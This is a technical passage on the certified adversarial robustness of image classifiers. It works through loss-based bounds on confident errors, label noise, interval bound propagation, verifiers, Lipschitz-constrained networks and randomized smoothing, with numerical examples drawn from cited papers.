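High dimension alone does not make the assumption fail, though. Pal and colleagues construct two equally common classes on a high-dimensional sphere. The first is concentrated around a point P, with distances from P uniformly distributed between 0 and 0.1, whatever the dimension. The ball of radius 0.01 around P then holds a tenth of the class, or 5% of all data. A ball of radius 0.11 around any point of the first class's region contains that smaller ball, so the assumption holds there with r = 0.11 whenever q is below 5%. Confident predictions of the second class must therefore lie some distance from the first.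 The second class is spread evenly over the rest of the sphere, as thinly as the data in the cube, so the argument puts no such limit on confident predictions of the first class.

### Noisy labels, and inputs with no data nearby

The separation property counts errors against recorded labels. Suppose there are two classes, 5% of the recorded labels are wrong at random, and a network is 0.9-confident of the true class at every data point. Each mislabelled point then counts as a confident error, so q cannot be below 0.05 even though the network makes no mistakes. In the other class's region, only 95% of the data have that class's label, so a ball there must contain more than 0.05/0.95 = 5.3% of the data. With clean labels, q might be close to zero and a tiny ball would be enough.

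Some inputs have no certain label, as when experts disagree about a scan. The other-class region must then be redefined, for example as the inputs where class j has a probability below one half. If the whole ball around w lies in that region, more than half of its data have labels other than j, so a ball that holds 2q of the data is enough.

Randomness in the labels can also make a classifier unstable while its accuracy stays high. *Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples* (Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri, 2017) proves that instability arises in nearest-neighbour classifiers that use a fixed number of neighbours. Under mild continuity conditions, the distance to a change of prediction shrinks to zero as the training set grows, wherever both labels occur with positive probability. With 5% label noise everywhere, the accuracy of a classifier that copies the nearest neighbour's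 label still approaches about 90.5%.

If there is no data within δ of z, the left side of the inequality P(x within δ of z and y ≠ j) ≤ q is zero, so the inequality holds for any model. It then gives no reason to believe the prediction at z, even if the network is confident, as networks often are at such points.

### Three distances that differ

The distance from z to the decision boundary is different from the distances used so far, from z to data of other classes and from z to the other-class region. All three differ in a variant of the running example where the data stay at −1 and +1, the true label changes at −0.3, and the model gives class + the probability sigmoid(1000x). At z = 0.01, the model's confidence in + is 0.99995. The nearest other-class data point is 1.01 away, the other-class region is 0.31 away, and the decision boundary is 0.01 away. For δ = 0.5, the worst-case loss is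 practically zero, so q is too.

Together with separation, this implies that z is more than 0.5 from the data at −1. Separation implies nothing about the 0.31, because the region between −0.3 and −0.5 is too far from any data for the ball assumption to hold with r at most δ. It can never give a bound on the 0.01, because the definition of separation does not involve where the prediction changes. A limit on how steeply the logits can change would give one.

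In high dimensions the three distances can differ by orders of magnitude. *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers* (2023) analyses two classes that fill the two halves of a ball, with the halves pulled slightly apart and the decision boundary midway between the flat faces. Almost all of a high-dimensional half-ball's volume lies close to its flat face. With 3,000 dimensions, a radius of 1 and a gap of 0.01, a typical data point is about 0.02 from the decision boundary and 0.025 from the nearest place where the other class can occur. A random data point of the other class is about 1.4 away, so distances between samples make the classes look much farther apart than they are.

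The same caution applies to measured gaps in real data. For MNIST, *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* reports a smallest ℓ∞ distance of 0.737 between training images of different digits, and 0.812 between a test image and a training image of another digit, against a usual attack radius of 0.1. These distances cover only images in the data set, and the region belonging to another class can come much closer than its nearest recorded image. The paper notes that there may be dogs that look like cats, and that standard data sets mostly leave them out. *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* (2021), which combines local robustness with this kind of separation to estimate how reliable a classifier will be in use, overstates the gap. It puts half the smallest distance between classes at 3 to 7 times the attack radius, but for MNIST the full distance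 is 7.4 times the radius and half of it is 3.7 times.

### Published results of the same form

The closest published result is a theorem in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, 2018). The paper models each class as a surface, and R is in effect half the smallest distance between the surfaces of different classes. Suppose a classifier is correct everywhere within R of every training point, and every point on a surface is within s of a training point of its own class. An input within t of a surface is then at most s + t from a training point of that class, so the classifier gets the input right if s + t ≤ R.

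This uses the triangle inequality in the same way, but replaces the ball assumption with a requirement on sampling density. The two requirements coincide when there are n equally likely data points and q is below 1/n, because then no data point can have a confident error and "probability above q" means at least one data point. When q is larger, a ball must hold more than qn points, because failures are allowed at some data points. By assuming no failures, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell get a result for predictions of any confidence.

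Wang and colleagues prove that a classifier voting over enough neighbours is, with high probability, robust at every point x that meets one condition. For every x′ within a given radius of x, the ball around x′ that holds a set probability must contain only inputs with the same clear majority label. The proof relies on how the classifier votes, so it does not carry over to a confident neural network.

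Khoury and Hadfield-Menell also show why a low training loss is a poor substitute for ε. If training points lie on a grid just dense enough for the balls around them to cover a flat two-dimensional sheet in d dimensions, their formula simplifies to π/d. This is the largest share of the volume within one ball radius of the sheet that the balls can fill. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and in that many dimensions the share is about 0.1%. A network can be correct in every training ball and still behave arbitrarily in the other 99.9%, where the balls around new data points largely lie.

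## How loose the loss-based bounds are

The arguments about a single prediction all depend on q being small. The formula q = ε/(−ln(1 − p)) gives only an upper limit, which can be far above the true share of confident errors. In the running example, it gives 5.5% at p = 0.9, but the true share is zero. Part of this excess comes from Markov's inequality, and choosing a different loss can reduce that part. Another part comes from ε, which nobody knows exactly for a real network.

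### When Markov's inequality is exact

The worst-case loss W is at least a = −ln(1 − p) at every data point with a p-confident error nearby. Markov's inequality bounds P(W ≥ a) by ε/a. This bound is loose because of the loss at points where W is below a and the excess over a at the other points. It is exact only if both are zero, so that W is either 0 or a at every data point.

The following model reaches the limit. Let ε = 0.1 and p = 0.99, and take 10,000 equally likely data points. In the balls around 217 of them, the model's worst output gives 0.99 to one wrong class and 0.01 to the true label, for a loss of 4.605. In the other 9,783 balls, it always gives the true label a probability of 1. (Softmax never outputs exactly 1, but large enough logits bring it arbitrarily close.) The average worst-case loss is then 0.1, and the share of data points with a confident error is at the limit of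 2.17%. A tighter bound therefore has to use more information about the losses than ε alone.

Unlike this model, trained networks have small losses at a great many points. Markov's inequality uses only the average loss, so the bound must allow for the possibility that the same total loss could come from a few confident errors. The whole 5.5% in the running example comes from these small losses.

### A steeper loss

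Cross-entropy makes the problem worse because its threshold grows slowly with p. With ε = 0.1, getting q down to 0.001 takes about 43 nines in p, which is too close to 1 for the 32-bit format common in machine learning. The largest number below 1 in that format is about 1 − 6 × 10⁻⁸, and at that confidence the bound is still 0.006.

Markov's inequality works with any loss that is never negative, including one that played no part in training. Let u be the true label's probability and take the loss 1/u − 1. It is zero when u = 1. At a p-confident error u is at most 1 − p, so the loss is at least 1/(1 − p) − 1 = p/(1 − p). If ε′ is the average worst-case value of this loss, then

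P(confident error within δ) ≤ ε′(1 − p)/p.

Each additional nine in p now divides the bound by about ten. In the running example, the lowest value of u in either ball is 0.881, so ε′ = 1/0.881 − 1 = 0.135. The table compares the two bounds for that model.

| Confidence p of the error | Cross-entropy, ε = 0.127 | Loss 1/u − 1, ε′ = 0.135 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.183 | 0.135 |
| 0.9 | 0.055 | 0.015 |
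| 0.99 | 0.028 | 0.0014 |
| 0.999 | 0.018 | 0.00014 |

For a given model, ε′ is at least as large as ε, because 1/u − 1 is at least −ln u for every u. The steeper loss, 1/u − 1, gives the tighter bound at p = 0.9 if ε′ is less than 3.9 times ε, and at p = 0.99 if ε′ is less than 21.5 times ε.

Both losses belong to a family called α-loss, which *A Tunable Loss Function for Robust Classification* (Sypherd, Diaz and colleagues, 2019) extended to include the steeper members. Setting α = 1 gives cross-entropy, α = 1/2 gives 1/u − 1, and the limit α → ∞ gives 1 − u. As α falls below 1, the loss puts increasing weight on outcomes the model gave a low probability.

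Because of that weight, a single image can make the better bound uninformative. Suppose that in a test set of 10,000 images, one image has a worst-case u of one in a million. It adds 0.0014 to the average cross-entropy, but 100 to the average of 1/u − 1. The bound at p = 0.99 then exceeds 1, whatever the model's results on the other 9,999 images. A mislabelled image can have this effect if the network assigns a probability very close to 1 to the right answer.

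The average of 1/u − 1 can even be infinite, in which case it gives no bound. This happens, for example, if there are two classes and the worst-case u is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. Exactly 1% of data points then have a 0.99-confident error nearby. The average cross-entropy is 1, which gives a bound of 21.7%. An intermediate member of the family, α = 2/3, also has a finite average and gives a bound of 11%.

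Training with the steeper loss also changes what confidence means. Sypherd and colleagues derive the output that minimises each loss when the label is uncertain. With two classes, one of which is correct 90% of the time, the best output for that class is 0.9 under cross-entropy but 0.75 under α = 1/2. In their image experiments, the best α was usually between 0.8 and 8, above 1/2. So it is more sensible to train with cross-entropy and use the steeper loss only to compute the bound.

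### Bounding the loss at one data point

All these formulas need an upper bound on the average worst-case loss, but attacks give only a lower bound. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) contrasts these lower bounds with certified training, which computes an upper bound on the worst-case loss and trains the network to reduce it.

Interval bound propagation (IBP), the basis of the leading methods of this kind, is simpler than the linear programs of Wong and Kolter. It tracks the range of values that each unit in the network can take. *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024) illustrates it with a toy network that outputs 2 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂), with both inputs between −1 and 1. The sum lies between −2 and 2, so the ReLU's output and the network's output both lie between 0 and 2. In a classifier, the same procedure gives a lower bound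 on the true label's lead over each other class, which yields an upper bound on W as in Wong and Kolter's method.

A low training loss from a recent certified method may not provide this upper bound. Mao and colleagues explain that the more effective methods train with approximations that can fall below the true worst-case loss. One of them, MTL-IBP, trains on a weighted average of the loss under an attack and the upper bound computed by IBP. A valid ε therefore requires recomputing the loss with a sound method after training.

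### From a sample to the whole distribution

Valid upper bounds on W at every test point do not by themselves bound its average over all data. Suppose one image in a million has an enormous loss. A random test set of 10,000 images contains no such image 99% of the time, so the test average is usually the same whether such images add 0.001 or 1,000 to the true average.

Statisticians have known about the general difficulty since Bahadur and Savage proved a theorem on it in 1956. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* gives a version for quantities that are unbounded in both directions, showing that no method that works for every distribution can return a confidence interval of finite length for the mean. Cross-entropy is unbounded only above, and *Finite-sample nonparametric mean tests* (2026) shows that knowing a quantity is never negative is enough for some valid tests about its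 mean. Such tests can show that ε is larger than some value, but the loss-based bounds need evidence that ε is small, which requires control over the losses that did not appear in the sample.

In *A note on generalization bounds for losses with finite moments*, Rodríguez-Gálvez, Rivasplata and colleagues (2024) get that control by assuming a limit on the average of some power of the loss. With a limit on the average square, the error term in their bounds shrinks like 1/√n for n training examples, and with higher powers it approaches 1/n. But the limit has to come from somewhere other than the data. *Catoni-style confidence sequences for heavy-tailed mean estimation* (2022) stresses that without a known limit of this sort, estimating a mean is provably impossible.

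Another way to bound the loss is to use the network's own limits. *Smoothness-Based Derandomization of PAC-Bayes Bounds* (2026) lists cross-entropy among the unbounded losses, but assumes that each fixed model has a bounded loss on the inputs it can receive. This is reasonable for images because pixel values have a fixed range, but the limit may be too large to help. If the loss can reach 1,000 and none of 10,000 test images has an extreme loss, we still can't rule out, at 95% confidence, that 3 in 10,000 images have one. Those images could add 0.3 to ε.

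An easier solution to the problem is to clip the loss, replacing W with a whenever W is larger than a. A data point with a confident error still has a clipped loss of a, so Markov's inequality gives the same kind of bound, with the average clipped loss in place of ε. This average is never larger than ε, so the new bound is at least as tight. The clipped loss divided by a lies between 0 and 1, and valid confidence intervals for the mean of such a quantity exist for any sample size. *Gaffke's confidence interval for the mean of bounded data is inadmissible* (2026) constructs one. Even Hoeffding's inequality, which is cruder, adds only 1.2 percentage points to the bound for 10,000 test images at 95% confidence.

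Clipping also makes the steeper loss usable. In the example where u was equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, clipping 1/u − 1 at 99 lowers its average from infinity to 4.6. The bound at p = 0.99 is then 4.7%, compared with a true share of 1%. But the clipping level depends on p, so each confidence level needs its own average.

### The floor set by the data

The data may prevent ε from being small, however well one estimates it. If two data points have different labels and their balls overlap, their average loss is at least ln 2, as in the running example at δ = 1. *Lower Bounds on Cross-Entropy Loss in the Presence of Test-time Adversaries* (Bhagoji, Cullina and colleagues, 2021) extends this to whole data sets with two classes. It uses a graph with one node per data point and links two points with different labels if their balls overlap. For linked points, the lowest probabilities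 that a model gives to the two true labels within their balls add up to at most 1. Minimising the average of −ln u under these constraints is a convex problem, and its minimum is the lowest worst-case cross-entropy that any classifier can reach on the data.

For example, suppose one point of class + is linked to two points of class −, and all three are equally likely. If the model gives the + point a probability u of being in its correct class, it can give each − point at most 1 − u for its own. The average loss is lowest at u = 1/3, where it is 0.637. The best classifier under this loss therefore misclassifies the + point with confidence 2/3.

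Bhagoji and colleagues computed the lower bound for pairs of classes from three image sets, using 5,000 training images per class. In the ℓ₂ norm, the bound stayed at zero up to a radius of about 3 for MNIST and about 4 for CIFAR-10. They compared the bound with what training achieved on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images.

| Worst-case cross-entropy on Fashion-MNIST training images | Radius 4.6 | Radius 5.0 |
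|---|---|---|
| Floor for any classifier | 0.305 | 0.401 |
| Adversarial training | 0.349 | 0.451 |
| Training on softened labels derived from the floor | 0.326 | 0.419 |

The trained networks' losses were measured using attacks, so their true gaps to the floor may be larger. At radius 5.0, even a classifier exactly at the floor would get a bound of only 17% on 0.9-confident errors. The floor limits what the theorem can prove, but the classifier may still make no such errors. For example, a classifier that outputs one half everywhere has a loss of 0.693, which gives a bound of 30%, yet it never makes a confident error.

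The lower bound on loss computed from a sample also underestimates the bound for the whole distribution, because more data means more overlaps between the balls around differently labelled examples. Bhagoji and colleagues found in artificial data with a known distribution that this gap grows with the number of dimensions. A bound of zero on 10,000 images is therefore weak evidence that a near-zero loss is possible on new ones. On CIFAR-10 with the usual ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, nearly all differently labelled images are too far apart for their balls to overlap, so overlaps in the sample don't explain the high losses of trained networks.

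### Low loss without low error

When the floor is above zero, dividing the whole loss by a threshold gives a loose bound. The adversarially trained Fashion-MNIST network at radius 5.0 had a loss of 0.451. Proposition 2 of Wu and colleagues therefore allows errors near 65% of data points, but only 0.05 of the loss is above the floor. It would be better to convert this excess loss into an excess error rate, the amount by which the error rate under attack exceeds the lowest achievable rate.

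Frank (2025), in *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification*, proves bounds of this kind for two classes. If some classifier makes no errors under attack, the error rate under attack is at most the worst-case loss divided by the loss at a tie between the classes. For cross-entropy, the loss at a tie is ln 2, so the bound matches Proposition 2. The case where every classifier makes some errors under attack is harder, but the excess error is still at most a constant times the excess loss if one class remains clearly more likely than the other at every point, even after the adversary's best attack.

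The constant can be large. In one of Frank's examples, the data lie on two intervals at least 2δ apart, the more likely label has a probability of 3/4, and the constant for cross-entropy is 20. An excess loss of 0.05 then guarantees nothing, and guaranteeing an error rate within five percentage points of the lowest requires an excess loss of at most 0.0025. Frank notes that the constant may not be the best possible.

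If the classes can be equally likely after the attack, a convex loss such as cross-entropy may give no guarantee about the excess error. In Frank's example, two equally common classes are both spread evenly over the same ball of radius δ. A classifier that always gives the same answer is wrong on half the data. Another model's score slightly favours class + everywhere except at the exact centre, where it slightly favours class −. An adversary can move any + point to the centre and any − point off it, so this model is wrong on all the data. As its scores shrink towards zero, its worst-case cross-entropy approaches ln 2, the lowest value possible here, but its error rate under attack stays at 100%.

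This happens because, when both labels are equally likely, the average of a convex loss at scores s and −s is never below the loss at zero. A score of zero is therefore optimal, and there the smallest change flips the prediction. Frank (2024), in *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier*, shows that under reasonable assumptions about the data, a convex loss avoids the failure exactly when the best classifier under attack is unique in a certain sense. Some non-convex losses avoid it for all data, but the standard examples are bounded, so the bounds they give on confident errors don't tend to zero as p approaches 1. The failure matters little if only confident errors are of concern, because the model in the example makes all its errors with confidence barely above one half, and the bounds at p = 0.9 still hold for it.

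### What the 300-image experiment established

The 300-image experiment of Wu and colleagues lets us compare the bound with a real network. Their attack found 0.9-confident errors near 26 of the images for the adversarially trained, or robust, network and near 277 for the ordinary one. By Chebyshev's inequality, the share observed in 300 images differs from the true share by 0.1 or more with probability at most 1/(4 × 0.1² × 300), or 8.3%. By their Proposition 4, confident errors therefore lie near at most 18.7% of data points for the robust network and near at least 82.3% for the ordinary one, each with 90% probability.

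The claim about the ordinary network holds, because each of the 277 errors is an input that anyone can check, and any errors the attack missed would only raise the share. The claim about the robust network doesn't follow, because 274 failed searches don't prove that there was nothing to find. The calculation bounds only how often this particular attack succeeds. The search also covered a radius of 0.030, slightly less than the 8/255 = 0.0314 in the proposition.

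Another experiment in the same paper contradicts the upper limit of 18.7%. Wu and colleagues attacked 1,000 test images that the robust network classified correctly. They used a stronger version of Mądry and colleagues' attack, with ten random starts and 100 steps, to maximize the network's confidence in each wrong class. At the same radius of 0.030, they found 0.9-confident errors near 29.7% of these images. The network classifies 87.3% of clean images correctly, so such errors exist near at least 26% of all test images, well above the limit. The two results could agree only if the network's clean accuracy were below 63%.

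The bound is little better on this network. On its own, the network's accuracy under attack implies that ε is at least 0.376, so the limit at p = 0.9 is at least 16.3%. The confident errors raise ε further. The table adds up the losses that attacks have demonstrated per 1,000 test images, with the counts from Wu and colleagues scaled by the clean accuracy.

| Confidence of the error found | Images per 1,000 | Loss per image, at least | Total |
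|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 or more | 140 | 4.605 | 645 |
| 0.95 to 0.99 | 94 | 2.996 | 282 |
| 0.90 to 0.95 | 25 | 2.303 | 58 |
| Any other error | 283 | 0.693 | 196 |

The total is about 1,180, so ε is at least about 1.18 on these test images. At p = 0.9 the theorem can't give a limit below 51%, compared with the 26% that the attacks demonstrated. At p = 0.99 the figures are 26% and 14%. So a large part of the limit reflects real errors. Clipping the loss at 2.303 would lower the best possible limit at p = 0.9 to 34%.

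The cross-entropy bound halves between p = 0.9 and p = 0.99, and the share of images with a demonstrated error nearly halves too, from 26% to 14%. The bound's slow decline therefore isn't especially pessimistic here either.

### Counting with a verifier

These figures describe one network from 2017, and researchers now have better tools for cases where an attack finds no error. A verifier, a program that tries to prove robustness at one input, can prove that no error exists nearby. Ruling out confident errors is also easier than proving full robustness. When a classifier makes an error with 0.9 confidence, the wrong class's logit exceeds the true label's by at least ln 9 ≈ 2.197. To rule out such errors, it is enough to prove that no other class leads the true label by that much anywhere in the ball, whereas a robustness certificate requires proof that no other class leads at all. Verifiers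 already compute bounds on these logit differences.

The share of test points where the proof fails is an upper limit on the share with a confident error. This limit is never looser than the one from Markov's inequality, provided that both use the same upper bounds on W. Each point where the proof fails has a bound of at least a, so these points alone contribute at least a times their share to the average bound. Counting failures ignores the small losses on all the other points and avoids heavy tails, since each point counts as 0 or 1.

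Mao and colleagues' results for errors of any confidence show how precisely a verifier and attacks can bound the share of images with an error nearby. For a network trained with IBP on MNIST, with an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1, the verifier certified 98.26% of test images and attacks failed on 98.27%, so between 1.73% and 1.74% of the test images have an error nearby. Proposition 2 could match this only if the average loss were about 0.012, with no loss on the images that have no error nearby. If the 10,000 test images were a fresh random sample, the share in the whole distribution would be at most about 2.0% with 95% confidence. But Kaulen and colleagues report that tuning on the test set is common in this field, and cite Mao and colleagues as an example. When Kaulen and colleagues tuned on separate images instead, the results were always worse.

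Counting works only if the verifier succeeds on most points, which usually requires training the network to be verifiable. The following results are for CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8/255.

| Training method | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 78.7% | 35.9% | about 0% |
| IBP | 48.5% | 35.5% | 35.3% |

For the adversarially trained network, the verifier certified none of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each. Both networks withstand attacks about equally often, but only the second has proven robustness, and its clean accuracy is 30 percentage points lower. Kaulen and colleagues found that progress at this radius has stalled, with the oldest methods still among the best. Verification is also slow. Checking their MTL-IBP networks at a radius of 2/255 took 1,311 hours, although a shorter time limit per image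 cut this to 208 hours without changing which networks performed best.

Markov's inequality is useful when only an average loss is available, and it gives a limit for every p from that single number. A developer may publish the average worst-case loss without the loss at each test point, and theories of generalization often bound the expected loss on new data directly. Anyone who has a sound upper bound on the loss at each test point can do at least as well on that test set by counting the points whose bound reaches the relevant threshold.

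## From a confidence score to a distance from the decision boundary

A bound on how quickly the logits can change limits how close a confidently classified input can be to the decision boundary, whereas a low worst-case loss does not.

### The conversion

Suppose the model predicts class j at x with confidence at least p. By the same calculation as for the logit loss, its logit then leads that of every other class k by at least ln(p/(1 − p)):

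zⱼ − zₖ ≥ ln(p/(1 − p)).

Now suppose that every difference of two logits has Lipschitz constant L, which means that moving the input by a distance t changes the difference by at most Lt. The prediction can change only where another class's logit catches up with that of class j. A gap that starts at ln(p/(1 − p)) and shrinks by at most L per unit of distance can't close before the input has moved by

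ln(p/(1 − p))/L.

The decision boundary is therefore at least this far from x. With p = 0.99 and L = 10, the gap is at least 4.595, so the distance is at least 0.46.

In the running example, the gap between the two logits is 4x, so L = 4. At the data point +1, the confidence is 0.982 and the gap is 4, which gives a distance of 1. The boundary is at 0, so the bound is exact. It is exact at every other input too, because the gap changes at the same rate everywhere.

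With three or more classes, the confidence understates the logit margin. The logits 3, 1 and 0 give a confidence of 0.844, which guarantees a margin of at least 1.69, while the true margin is 2. The difference can be much larger when there are many classes. If a model gives one of 1,000 classes a probability of 0.5 and spreads the rest evenly, the logit margin is ln 999 = 6.9, but the formula based on confidence gives a distance of zero. When the logits are available, it is therefore better to divide the logit margin itself by L.

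The same reasoning limits how far the confidence can fall near the input. Moving the input a distance t multiplies the ratio of any other class's probability to class j's by at most e^(Lt), so the log-odds ln(p/(1 − p)) of class j fall by at most Lt. With p = 0.99 and L = 10, class j still has a probability of at least 0.93 after a move of 0.2.

### Why confidence means nothing here without L

Multiplying all logits by a positive constant multiplies every gap and L by that constant. Their ratio and the decision boundary stay the same, but the confidence changes. At x = 0.1 in the running example, multiplying all logits by 25 raises the confidence from 0.599 to 0.99995. The gap grows from 0.4 to 10 and L from 4 to 100, so the boundary is still 0.1 away. Temperature scaling multiplies all logits by a positive constant, so recalibrating a network with it leaves all certified radii unchanged.

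Comparing two networks' confidences therefore doesn't show which one has the more distant decision boundary. Brau and colleagues point out that an ordinary network can have a much larger margin at an input than a network with a controlled Lipschitz constant, yet lose that margin after a much smaller change to the input.

Networks built for certification can have very low confidence even in predictions that are certifiably robust. Many of these networks are 1-Lipschitz in the ℓ₂ norm, which means that the vector of logits moves no further than the input does. The gap between two logits can then change by at most √2 per unit of distance, when one falls as fast as the other rises. The certified radius is therefore the logit margin, the gap between the top two logits, divided by √2. A margin of 0.60 is enough to certify a radius of 108/255, a common test value. If there are ten classes and the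 other nine logits are tied, that margin corresponds to a confidence of 17%.

A confidence of 0.99 in such a network would imply a margin of at least 4.6 and a certified radius of at least 3.25, nearly eight times the test value. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) concludes that Lipschitz-constrained networks can't learn large margins because their capacity is limited. Dividing their logits by a small temperature would raise the confidence to any level without changing the guarantee. One common training loss for these networks includes such a temperature. It also subtracts a constant from the true label's logit, so that this logit has to exceed the others by more than the constant.

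### Finding a usable L

A network made of linear layers and ReLU units has a finite Lipschitz constant, but we don't learn its value by training the network. The simplest upper bound is the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants. In the ℓ₂ norm, the constant is 1 for a ReLU layer, and for a linear layer it is the largest singular value of the weight matrix, which is the greatest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector.

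The product is usually far too large, because it is accurate only when every layer stretches most in the same direction. Suppose one layer triples the first coordinate and divides the second by three, and the next layer does the opposite. Together they leave the input unchanged, so the true constant is 1, but each layer's constant is 3 and the product is 9. Ten such pairs give a bound of about 3.5 billion. The product also doesn't account for which ReLU units can be active together. A network that computes |x| as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) never changes faster than x, but the product of its layer norms is 2.

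*Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation* (Hein and Andriushchenko, 2017) explains why even the exact global Lipschitz constant can give a poor certificate. An ideal robust classifier has nearly constant outputs over large regions, with sharp transitions between them. The steepest of these transitions determines the global constant, so the certificate can be poor even for inputs far from that transition.

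Their solution is to measure the slope only near the input:

1. Choose a radius R and find the steepest slope of each gap zⱼ − zₖ anywhere within R of x.
2. Divide each gap at x by its steepest slope, and take the smallest result.
3. If this exceeds R, reduce it to R, because the slope beyond R is unknown.
4. Repeat for other values of R and keep the largest result.

Suppose the gap in a one-dimensional model is 40x between −0.1 and 0.1, and stays at 4 to the right and −4 to the left, with the corners slightly rounded. The point x = 1 is at distance 1 from the decision boundary, but the global constant of 40 gives a certified radius of 0.1. A ball of radius 0.9 around x contains only the flat part, so the local method certifies about 0.9.

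Hein and Andriushchenko also bound the slopes of the gaps between logits directly, instead of adding up the slopes of the separate logits. In the running example, adding 100x to both logits would leave every probability unchanged. The logits' separate constants would be 102 and 98, for a sum of 200, while the gap's constant would still be 4.

Hein and Andriushchenko tested the method on networks with a single hidden layer of 1,024 units, trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Depending on the data and the training method, the local certificates were on average between about 1.4 and 8 times as large as the global ones. The local bound is exact for linear classifiers but was very loose for some other models. For one Gaussian-kernel classifier on MNIST, the average certified radius was 0.045, while the attack altered the prediction with an average change of 3.12. The true distance is somewhere between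 the two. The computation needed to bound the local slope rises quickly with the number of layers, and they left tight bounds for deep networks as an open problem.

Later work mostly avoids the problem by building networks for which the product of layer constants is a good bound. An orthogonal matrix preserves the length of every vector, so in a stack of orthogonal layers, no layer stretches a direction that another shrinks. *LipNeXt* keeps its weight matrices orthogonal by constraining each training step to the set of orthogonal matrices. Once L is known, certifying a prediction takes a single run of the network. A global L also applies to every possible input, including those far from the data.

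These certificates still underestimate the distance to the decision boundary wherever the logit margin shrinks more slowly than L allows on the way there. In the two-class case, the certificate equals the true distance if the margin shrinks at its maximum rate along the shortest path to the boundary. Brau and colleagues describe signed distance classifiers, which are designed to have this property.

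Attention layers, the main component of transformers, don't have a finite Lipschitz constant over all possible inputs. They multiply parts of the input by each other, so their slope grows without limit as the input grows. Some modified versions of attention have a finite constant, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

### Voting over noisy copies

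Randomized smoothing provides a known slope for any classifier, including a transformer. The noise in each copy of an input x is Gaussian, with standard deviation σ and independent in every coordinate, and the votes come from the original network, called the base classifier. Let v be the share of the vote that the winning class would get from infinitely many copies. Cohen and colleagues proved that the smoothed classifier returns the same class at every point closer to x, in the ℓ₂ norm, than

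σΦ⁻¹(v).

Here Φ(a) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below a, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse function. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.99) = 2.326.

To see why this holds, suppose an adversary moves x by a distance t. The cloud of noisy copies moves with it, but the old and new clouds overlap, so many of the votes stay the same. The proof assumes only that the winning class got a share v of the original votes, so it must cover the worst case, in which the winner loses as many votes as possible. In that case, the winning class occupies exactly the points that the move makes less likely relative to the others, which are those furthest back along the direction of the move. A flat boundary at right angles to the move then divides the input space, and the base classifier assigns everything behind it to the winning class and everything in front of it to a single rival.

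This reduces the problem to one dimension:

1. Measure each copy's position along the direction of the move, with x at 0. The original positions are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation σ.
2. The region behind the flat boundary contains a share v of the copies, so the boundary must be at σΦ⁻¹(v).
3. The move shifts the mean to t. The share of copies behind the boundary becomes Φ(Φ⁻¹(v) − t/σ).
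4. This is more than one half as long as t < σΦ⁻¹(v), so up to that distance the class keeps its majority.

With v = 0.99 and σ = 0.5, the certified radius is 1.16. The winning class keeps at least 91% of the votes if the input moves by 0.5, and at least 63% if it moves by 1.

The third step also shows how smoothing relates to the Lipschitz method. A move of t lowers Φ⁻¹(v) by at most t/σ, so this transformed vote share has a Lipschitz constant of 1/σ. Dividing Φ⁻¹(v) by this constant gives the certified radius, just as dividing the logit margin by L does. Unlike L, this constant is known without analyzing the network, because σ is a chosen setting.

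If v is the only thing known about the base classifier, no larger radius can be certified. For any longer move, Cohen and colleagues construct a base classifier that has the same vote share at x but a different majority class after the move. When the base classifier has a flat boundary, the certified radius equals the true distance to that boundary. In the running example, the vote share at +1 is 97.7% with σ = 0.5 and 84.1% with σ = 1. Both give a certified radius of 1, which is the true distance.

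Real networks rarely have such a simple boundary, so the true distance is usually longer than the certified radius. Assuming that all the remaining votes go to one rival makes the certified radius smaller still. If the closest rival's share w is known, the radius is (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(v) − Φ⁻¹(w)). A class with 45% of the votes whose closest rival has 5% gets a radius of 0.76σ from this formula, whereas the simpler formula certifies nothing.

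### A vote share is not a confidence

A vote share of 0.99 differs from a softmax confidence of 0.99 because each noisy copy counts as one vote, whether the base classifier assigns it to a class with confidence 0.51 or 0.99. Multiplying the logits by a positive constant would change these confidences without changing any votes.

*Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2020) compared softmax scores with certified radii for networks that Cohen and colleagues had trained. With σ = 0.25, the two had very little correlation. Some CIFAR-10 images had high scores and small radii, and many ImageNet images had low scores and large radii.

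The certificate also applies only to the smoothed classifier. With σ = 0.5, a typical noisy copy of a CIFAR-10 image is at a distance of about 28 from the original, so almost none of the votes come from within the certified radius of 1.16. The certificate would remain valid even if the base classifier assigned 0.99 confidence to a different class at x. A company that certifies the smoothed version of its network but deploys the original therefore has no guarantee.

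### The limit set by sampling

To estimate the vote share, Cohen and colleagues first use 100 noisy copies to guess the winning class. They then draw n new copies and compute a lower confidence limit for that class's vote share. The limit exceeds the true share with probability at most α. If the limit is above one half, they use it in place of v. Otherwise the procedure abstains.

Using a finite number of samples limits the certified radius. Even if the base classifier assigns all n noisy copies to the same class, the lower limit on that class's probability is only α^(1/n). With n = 100,000 and α = 0.001, that is 0.99993, and the radius is 3.81σ. The true radius could be infinite, as it is when the base classifier predicts the same class everywhere.

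| Noisy copies | Largest certifiable radius, α = 0.001 | With σ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3.20σ | 0.80 |
| 100,000 | 3.81σ | 0.95 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.35σ | 1.09 |

Ten times as much computation adds only about half of σ to the ceiling on the certified radius. Increasing σ raises the ceiling much faster, but the noise hides more of the image, and the smoothed classifier makes more mistakes. In Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet experiments, clean accuracy fell from 67% with σ = 0.25 to 44% with σ = 1.

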